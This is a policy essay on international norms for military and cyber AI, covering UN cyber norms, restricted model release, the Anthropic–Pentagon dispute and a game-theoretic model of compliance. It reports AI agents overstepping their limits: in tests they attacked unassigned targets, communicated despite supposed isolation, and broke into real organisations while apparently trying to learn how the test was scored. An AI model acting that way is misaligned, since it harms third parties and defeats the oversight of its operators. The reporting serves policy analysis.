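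States could fix some of this without a new norm. In 2021 they added explanatory guidance to the eleven UN norms, and they could add that a state that releases an agent it cannot confine is responsible for any damage the agent causes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* proposes a minimum rule that an AI system's actions must always be attributable to a person, a company or a state. That would establish who is accountable for an attack, but not whether they intended it.

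None of the eleven norms comes close to banning agents that break into systems without a person's approval. South Africa and Bangladesh called for new norms that take account of AI, but the working group that ended in 2025 could not agree on any new norm. The Global Mechanism can take up the question, since it has no expiry date and its first chair also co-chairs a UN dialogue on AI governance. But it decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

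One existing norm does concern tools. Under it, states should prevent the spread of "malicious ICT tools and techniques". Whether this covers a powerful AI model depends on what "malicious" means, since defenders use the same models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponisation that would settle the question. Under this definition, a system counts as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm, including digital harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause such harm. A model that can produce working attacks on unknown flaws would therefore count as weaponised, whatever its developer intended.

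An advantage of this definition is that nobody needs to prove intent. But the definition also classifies the best defensive tools as weapons, including those a hospital's security staff would most want. It is a better reason to be careful about who receives a model than to prohibit the model.

### Cost, speed and intent

In their 2025 report, states noted that AI models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity. A difficult intrusion used to need a skilled team, which limited how many governments and gangs could attempt one. If a model can do much of the work, the norm has to restrain many more actors, most of them newcomers.

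AI's speed mainly hurts defenders. The EU told the Global Mechanism that new AI models exploit previously unknown flaws almost as soon as someone discovers them, so victims have less time to patch their systems. The Red Cross told the same session that AI would increase the speed and scale of cyber operations, and warned of indiscriminate attacks and "uncontrolled escalation".

The 2015 experts had already listed speed and uncertain attribution among the dangers of cyberspace, and AI makes both problems worse. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its habits, such as reused code or regular working hours. An AI agent that writes new code for each target may leave fewer such patterns, and unrelated attackers who use the same model may look alike.

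Unclear intent is a newer difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, of a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, the public cannot use this version of Astra, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But the test shows that an agent can begin an attack that its operator neither ordered nor wanted, a case that the word "intentionally" leaves out.

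### The break-ins of 2026

The same thing happened outside a simulation in July 2026. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

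METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

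Nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a defence ministry during a crisis, its officials would have had nine days to suspect a rival government and perhaps act on that suspicion. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September could help in such a case if the company found out quickly and told its government.

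Governments mostly treated the break-ins as failures of corporate safety. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was already investigating the large developers before OpenAI's disclosure. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

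The UN norms seem to have played no part in this, which is unsurprising since they address states. The UN also makes it hard for outside organisations to take part in its talks. EU Cyber Direct reports that 92 applied for accreditation to the Global Mechanism and states blocked 50 of them, and that any one state can block an applicant without giving a reason.

### What a disclosure proves

When a company admits a break-in and regrets it, it concedes that it did something wrong, which is the kind of evidence of a norm that Finnemore and Sikkink look for. Besides publishing reports, the companies took steps that cost them money, and these are better evidence than an apology. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September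 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The companies may have had reasons other than a norm to disclose these incidents. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, and a company that conceals a break-in may worsen its legal position. OpenAI also could hardly have kept the July attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it. Disclosure of an incident that a company could easily have hidden would be stronger evidence of a norm. Some developers may have hidden such incidents, which would not appear in any count of disclosures.

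The companies regretted losing control of their agents, but they did not apologise for building systems that can attack networks or for testing how well they do it. Their conduct supports a standard that an agent may attack a system only if the system's owner has agreed. This is close to the candidate ban on agents that attack on their own. It also matches criminal law, so a new company in the United States or Europe would be subject to it from its first day.

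Breaking into foreign computers without permission is a large part of intelligence agencies' work, so an agency that used an AI agent for this would not see the owner's consent as relevant. The companies' embarrassment in 2026 is therefore good evidence of what people expect of AI developers, but very weak evidence of what governments will do with the same systems.

### Withholding the strongest cyber abilities

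Developers can also limit offensive AI by deciding who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It said it did so because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders needed time to repair them first.

OpenAI moved in the same direction in stages. In February, as a precaution, it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "High" cyber risk. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first "Critical" model and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the safeguards over time, so it is delaying the spread of these abilities more than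 prohibiting it.

| Developer | What it did in 2026 | Did it withhold cyber abilities? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Yes |
| OpenAI | Limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | Yes |
| Google | Restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon | Possibly |
| Meta | Delayed a Muse model, but published the smaller Muse Glimmer | Partly |
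| xAI | Released Grok 4.6 | No comparable restriction is publicly known |
| Xiaomi, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | Published the trained parameters of leading models | No |

Google may have had other reasons for its restriction, because companies also limit a launch when they are short of computing power. Meta's position is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, which suggests he expected his audience to approve. A month earlier he had urged the American government to lower the barriers to open models.

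Two companies have released models with limits and given cyber risk as their reason. This practice would be a norm if a rival that released an equally capable model without limits had to justify itself to customers, governments and other developers. By autumn 2026, no developer had tested this by releasing without limits a model that it rated as critical.

The American government has given the practice some support. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that cybersecurity concerns led the Trump administration to provide for official review of advanced models before release, though participation is voluntary and the benchmarking is classified. A common check helps the companies that take part, but it does little for developers in other countries because they aren't allowed to read the standard they would need to follow.

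Newcomers may also resent restricted release. In 2025, states insisted that measures against commercial hacking tools should not prevent developing countries from obtaining technology for lawful purposes. Gupta and Reddie criticise "security-through-scarcity" in AI policy generally, because it makes poorer countries dependent on services from richer ones. A hospital in Ghana that is not on Anthropic's list can't use the restricted model to find its own weaknesses, yet it will be exposed when a similar model becomes available to everyone. This makes restricted release look rather like the promise not to test anti-satellite missiles, which came from a country that already had them. Developers could answer much of this objection by giving early access to defenders in more countries.

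### What four to seven months can buy

AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, run it privately and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take it back.

If the lag also holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between early January and early April 2027. Restraint by OpenAI can give defenders a few months with the better tool, but it can't prevent the open-weight model from appearing.

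How much this helps depends on how fast people fix software. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A flaw that Astra's testers found on the first day would have a fix by early December, leaving users one to four months to install it. A flaw found two months later would have a fix at the beginning of February, which is a month too late if the lag is four months and two months early if it is seven.

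The benefit is greatest for phones and web browsers, which update themselves, and smallest for hospital equipment and industrial controllers, which their owners may leave unchanged for years. These are among the systems the UN norm on critical infrastructure is supposed to protect.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete 80 per cent of the time, as measured by METR, doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, an open model four to seven months behind the leading models could handle tasks between about a half and a third as long. This comparison is rough because it applies a general measure to a lag in cyber skills, but it suggests that attackers with an open model are less capable than those with a leading model and can still do harm.

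Restraint might lengthen the lag, because developers can train a model partly on a stronger model's answers, and they have fewer answers to copy when few people can use the stronger model. But a thief who stole the restricted model would end the lag at once. Gupta and Reddie add that dangerous systems need not be large, since someone can build a specialised one with good data and modest hardware. Their main military examples are small models that Ukraine uses on the battlefield and a dataset for recognising radars and missile equipment on warships. These examples support the claim less well for hacking, which seems to depend more on general skill with software.

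The leaders could renew the advantage by withholding each new generation of models from the public for about half a year, so that defenders always have a better model than everyone else. Every developer near the frontier would have to take part, because the head start lasts only until a developer who hasn't joined releases a comparable model. If a rival one month behind published its model in full, defenders would have a one-month head start, however careful OpenAI and Anthropic had been.

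The Chinese developers in AISI's estimate are far enough behind to leave some time, but they have not adopted the practice, and they would give up more than OpenAI does by adopting it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can let in a few testers, watch what they do and widen access later. An open-weight developer has no such intermediate stage, so it would have to keep its most capable models unpublished for a time. Several of these companies attract users abroad by publishing their models openly.

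## Can AI developers hold a line that others will cross?

Promising never to let an army use a model for a certain purpose can cost a developer more than withholding the model for a few months. The developer still hopes to sell a withheld model later, but a rival that has made no such promise can take the military contract. AI researchers and companies have made such promises since 2015, and the largest companies have mostly weakened theirs. In 2026 Anthropic kept two limits on military use, and the American government shut it out of military work.

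### What the researchers promised

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI researchers signed it. They argued that these weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power had built them, terrorists and dictators would soon get them too. Two years later, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the members of the CCW asking for protection from the same weapons.

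Both letters asked governments to act but did not commit their signatories to anything. In 2018 the institute published a pledge in which Google's laboratory DeepMind, Elon Musk and many others promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody checks whether they comply, and a company that sells a general-purpose model can deny that it supports any particular weapon.

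A maker's pledge also doesn't control what buyers do. In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics in the United States and Unitree in China, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese troops used a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model in a military exercise. Unitree said it did not sell to the army.

### Google and OpenAI change their rules

Google made the best-known company pledge under pressure from its staff. In 2017 it began working on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build warfare technology, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse.

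In June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out, among other things, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with militaries in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

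Google deleted the list in February 2025 and replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Deleting the list did not strictly contradict the pledge DeepMind had signed in 2018, because a company can make weapons that are not autonomous. But the new wording doesn't rule out any particular weapon.

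OpenAI's rules changed in a similar way. Until January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the ban on military use and kept a narrower one on using its services to develop or use weapons. It did not announce the change, which the news site *The Intercept* noticed two days later. By the end of the year OpenAI was working with Anduril, an arms company, on defences against drones.

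Both companies rewrote their promises before doing what they had ruled out, so neither openly broke its promise. OpenAI only had to edit a web page, whereas the states that left the landmine treaty had to give six months' notice.

### How Anthropic came to refuse

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic drew its line at lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which its terms for military users had always prohibited. By January 2026, those terms allowed Claude to assist with offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

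In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats are inconsistent, since the first treats the company as a danger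 and the second as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. His under secretary Emil Michael had written the memo justifying it, but on the morning of 4 March he was still emailing Amodei about a contract and thought they were "very close". As of September, no other American company had received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

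Anthropic's limits had never kept Claude out of wars, and the armed forces did not stop using it at once. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* notes that in March the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument is that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the country fights, within the law. Voters can remove those leaders, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier may forbid a lawful use of its product, it has what Hegseth called "veto power" over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, makes the same argument. According to MeriTalk, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department,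 "not a tech company".

The Pentagon also argued that the limits created doubt during operations, when officers need to know that their software will work. The America First Policy Institute holds that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. The Pentagon pointed to two incidents. In the first, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In the second, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites a report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

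The worry about doubt has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A refusal during a battle would be much worse. Having to call a company for permission during an attack would also be bad, even if Anthropic meant the offer of exceptions as a concession.

But Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts or alter a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. Testing won't reveal every request a model will refuse, but that is true of any supplier's model. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

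The democratic argument is stronger, though it supports less than the Pentagon claimed. A company that declines to sell for one purpose does not stop the government from buying elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors.

Supporters of a norm want all vendors to refuse, but if they succeeded, private companies really would be denying an elected government a lawful weapon. Such refusals can make a practice harder, but a determined government looks for a substitute. In the United States, for example, drug makers including Pfizer stopped selling their products for lethal injections. The death penalty remained lawful, but some states had trouble carrying it out, and in 2024 Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas.

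### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that models like Claude were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael that this judgement came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the military's expertise. Language models can produce answers their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when the models act with little supervision.

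The limit on surveillance was about rights as well as errors. Anthropic argued that AI changes what a government can learn about its citizens, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Officials can already buy or collect scattered facts about a person, and a model can assemble them for millions of people at once. A promise to do only what is lawful gives little protection if the law does not yet address this capability.

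The first argument is modest for a company accused of trying to dictate policy. A manufacturer that knows its product is unfit for some purpose ought to say so, and customers usually want to hear it. But the argument holds only while the product is unreliable. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and said Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. Anthropic's position is closer to a safety warning, which it could lift if the weapons tested well, than to a taboo, which would forbid them however well they worked.

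The argument about law also applies to weapons. American policy permits autonomous weapons after review, so "all lawful uses" can include them. The Pentagon said publicly in February that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. If that was true, accepting the two limits would have changed little in practice, and its refusal suggests that it cared most about who sets the limits.

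### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March, because each of the two laws sends challenges to a different court.

Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and gave her final judgment on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) summarises her three grounds: the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing, and exceeded the powers that Congress gave the defence secretary. The federal law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do that. She also cancelled Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

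On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that much depended on the wording of the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive is irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company may have "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", coming after "sabotage", must mean something deceptive or hostile, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that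 enforced terms it disliked.

The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law, so both rulings can stand on that point, but the two courts disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms, and noted that the department had never retaliated during the company's years of public advocacy. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The insults that Trump and Hegseth posted on 27 February support her view, but the Pentagon had demanded the same contract terms for months, and it would probably have dropped a company that refused them quietly. The severity of the punishment, though, is harder to explain without the publicity.

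Neither judgment protects the refusal itself. Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. But she protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government without further penalties, which matters for a norm because somebody has to be able to say that a use is wrong.

The Washington ruling also makes it riskier for a developer to train a limit into its model than to write one into a contract. A contractual limit works only if the customer keeps its word, and Anthropic could neither enforce its limits technically nor see whether the Pentagon was keeping them. A trained limit is harder to evade, but the majority called that kind of limit manipulation. Under this ruling, an American company that built a strict standard into its products could lose its military customers.

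Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. At that point the court had not decided whether to do so, and the government's appeal against Lin's March order was also unresolved.

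Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors can still use Claude in their other work, and other federal agencies can buy it.

### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth's January order meant that any company signing a new AI contract with the Pentagon had to accept lawful use as the general standard. The companies differed in what they added to that standard.

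OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's limits. It published part of its contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" but prohibits using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That condition makes the limit much weaker, because department policy does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI replied that the contract locked in the rules in force when it signed, and that its models would run only on cloud servers with its own safeguards, which would make them hard to build into a weapon. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. They do offer more than a promise alone, but under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning they too might count as manipulation.

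After criticism from users and employees, OpenAI added a clause in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Google's contract for classified work is not public, but *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in April that it allows any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Musk's xAI accepted all lawful uses in February, according to press reports, and has announced no exceptions.

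| Company | Its earlier rule | Reported or published terms in 2026 | Compared with Anthropic's limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No military use, until January 2024 | All lawful purposes, with clauses on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Weaker on weapons, closer on surveillance |
| Google | No weapons, until February 2025 | Any lawful purpose, with a statement of what the models "should not" do | Weaker on both |
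| xAI | No comparable rule | All lawful uses | Absent |

OpenAI and Google still chose to mention autonomous weapons and surveillance in contracts with a customer that had just punished a company for insisting on limits. By the test of justification, this is some evidence of a norm. But the wording lets the government decide what counts as enough control, which is the arrangement Russia wants for states.

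### Companies that never made the promise

Some newcomers sell to armies from the start. Palantir, which makes data software, began in 2003 with American intelligence agencies in mind and took on Maven work after Google left. Anduril, founded in 2017, and the German company Helsing, founded in 2021, build armed drones. Engineers join these companies knowing what they make, so a protest like the one at Google in 2018 is unlikely.

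Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, rejects the idea that autonomy is the less moral choice, arguing that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. The comparison is fair for weapons aimed at vehicles, but it doesn't help much with weapons that have to tell fighters from civilians.

These companies have standards of their own. Helsing says it sells to democracies and keeps a person in or on the loop for critical decisions by its HX-2 strike drone. Defence companies see themselves as suppliers to responsible governments, which can fit with a standard of human control but not with refusing to arm the government. Any norm that reaches them will therefore have to come from their customers, through procurement rules and export licences.

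Michael relied on the same fact when he defended the designation on television on 20 November. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he asks who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He also claims that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in Lin's account, so he may have meant terms that the company had offered to drop.

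### Promises that depend on competitors

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth. The original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The shared date doesn't show that one decision influenced the other.

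Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. A pause adds little time for safety work when rivals are close behind, and it leaves the careful developer with less influence over what happens next.

A conditional promise is easier to believe than an absolute one because the company is less likely to have to choose between keeping it and falling behind. But the company judges for itself whether the condition holds. If several developers are level, none has a lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous their models are. Anthropic's policy places no duty on a newcomer that catches up with the frontier, but the newcomer's progress may release Anthropic from its own duty to pause.

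The limits on weapons had no such condition. Anthropic kept them although OpenAI, Google and xAI were all available to replace it. The difference makes sense if the two promises have different purposes. A pause is useful only if it slows the whole industry. But refusing to put an unreliable model in charge of a weapon prevents that model's mistakes even if a rival supplies another, though it doesn't prevent the rival model's mistakes. Someone who cares only about the number of autonomous weapons could reasonably find the refusal pointless, unless it changed what others were willing to do.

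### Did the dispute spread the norm or discourage it?

The refusal drew much wider public attention to a question that diplomats had discussed for twelve years. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On the day Anthropic sued in California, employees of OpenAI and Google applied to support it in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, even though their own companies stood to gain from its exclusion. In Washington, former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs for Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The America First Policy Institute filed the only one for the government.

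That imbalance makes support for a norm against autonomous weapons look stronger than it is. Many of the briefs came from business associations and free-speech groups, which have reasons to fear a government that blacklists its suppliers, regardless of that government's views on drones. People can believe that the Pentagon treated Anthropic unfairly and still want the military to have autonomous weapons.

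Employee pressure also achieved less than it had in 2018. It probably helped get the surveillance clause into OpenAI's contract, but it did not stop OpenAI or Google from signing. Google has become more willing to resist its staff. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The punishment hurt Anthropic but was far from ruinous. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most ever. Most of its customers are not armies, and some may have approved of what it did. The government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, because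 agencies wanted to use it.

A new company would have little of this protection. A start-up that earns nearly all its money from one defence ministry would lose that income at once if it insisted on the same two limits, and a court victory six months later might come too late to save it. Its investors would know this before it signed anything. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with a group of companies that included Reflection AI, a start-up founded in 2024. Reflection had no earlier pledge to revise, and the Pentagon had already set its terms when the company entered the market.

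Companies probably drew different lessons from the episode. Developers with a large civilian business saw that they could refuse and survive, while those that depend on military contracts saw that they should settle their terms quietly and leave the limits to the customer. The second lesson matters more for weapons, because companies that depend on military contracts are the most likely to build them. In China the lesson would be harsher, because a company that defied the army could hardly expect a judge to rule for it.

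## When would a newcomer find it worth complying?

A start-up that depends on one defence ministry for its income will probably build what the ministry orders, whatever its founders think of autonomous weapons. A state with a hostile neighbour may also be tempted to build them. Either might still comply with a norm if breaking it would leave them worse off in the long run. A repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice period after period, can show how large that loss has to be. The game is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the payoffs and the numbers below are invented.

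### An illustrative game

Suppose several states have an informal norm against deploying autonomous weapons that hunt people. If they all hold back, each receives a payoff of R per period. A state that secretly deploys the weapons while the others hold back receives T, which is more than R. If they all deploy, each receives P, which is less than R, because their advantages roughly cancel out and everyone is in more danger. A payoff in the next period is worth d times as much as the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. In each period, the others discover a secret deployment with probability p, and if they do, every state deploys from then on.

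A state that always holds back receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Call the value of secret deployment V. The state receives T now. By the next period, either the others have discovered the weapons, which leaves the state with P for good, or they haven't, and it has the same prospects as before:

V = T + d[pP/(1 − d) + (1 − p)V]

Collecting the V terms gives V(1 − d + dp) = T + dpP/(1 − d). Restraint pays if R/(1 − d) is at least V, which means

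R(1 − d) + dpR ≥ T(1 − d) + dpP

and therefore

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

For compliance to be worthwhile, the chance of discovery must be at least the gain from one period of cheating divided by the present value of everything the state would lose after discovery. The table shows this minimum for three players, with T = 5 and P = 1.

| Player | R | d | Gain from one period of cheating | Present value of the later loss | Detection rate needed |
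| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Threatened newcomer | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 (impossible) |

The incumbent might be a country with a strong conventional army. Mutual restraint preserves its lead, so it complies if the others have at least about a one in nine chance of discovering a breach in any period. The newcomer gains less from mutual restraint, which leaves it in a weaker position, so it complies only if that chance is at least about one in three.

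The threatened newcomer puts much less weight on the future, perhaps because it expects an invasion next year. No detection rate is high enough to make it comply. Even if the others were certain to discover the weapons after one period, the newcomer would gain 3 immediately from breaking the norm and lose only 1.5 in present value. A start-up with six months of cash is in much the same position.

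The formula does not include whether a state helped make the norm. A founding state with R = 2 and d = 0.6 would cheat, while a latecomer with R = 3 and d = 0.9 would comply if p were at least 0.11. Being a founder can still matter indirectly, because founders tend to write rules that suit them, which gives them a higher R. They may also be more embarrassed to break a promise they made themselves. But a founder under threat has the same reasons to cheat as any other state.

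The game also assumes that when one state cheats, all the others deploy too. That may be believable between two great powers, but hardly when the cheat is one small country, because each incumbent would be giving up a payoff of 3 for a payoff of 1 to punish a state that barely threatens it. The small country can work this out. Governments that used poison gas mostly used it against people who could not retaliate, and a newcomer with a weak enemy could reason the same way.

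If nobody retaliates, the newcomer goes on receiving 5 after discovery and has nothing to fear. The others therefore need a penalty that falls on the cheat alone. Suppose they impose a cost of S on it in every later period, whatever it does afterwards. It then receives T − S instead of P, and the condition becomes

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − T + S))

The penalty S deters only if it exceeds T − R, which is 3 for the newcomer. A penalty of 4 restores the original value of 0.33. A penalty of 6 lowers it to 0.11, which makes the newcomer as easy to restrain as the incumbent. Even the threatened newcomer would comply if the penalty were 6 and the chance of discovery were two in three.

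### Detection: software leaves little to inspect

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and that members of the chemical weapons treaty have declared 97 production facilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder case from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.

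No instrument can detect whether a weapon is autonomous. An autonomous drone can look just like a remotely controlled one, and its owner can change the software after an inspection. Sweijs and Romansky add that a weapon can switch between modes with and without AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar problem in data centres. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment at a nuclear plant, but permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them.

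Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, argue that inspectors of intangible technology should give up strict accounting and rely on risk assessment and spot checks. They cite a group of experts who examined 21 possible ways to verify the ban on biological weapons in the early 1990s and found that some could help in combination. The problem therefore isn't peculiar to software, but the precedent isn't encouraging, because governments never turned those measures into an inspection system. An informal norm also gives nobody a right to inspect, and Persi Paoli and colleagues add that verification has worked when a binding treaty supported it.

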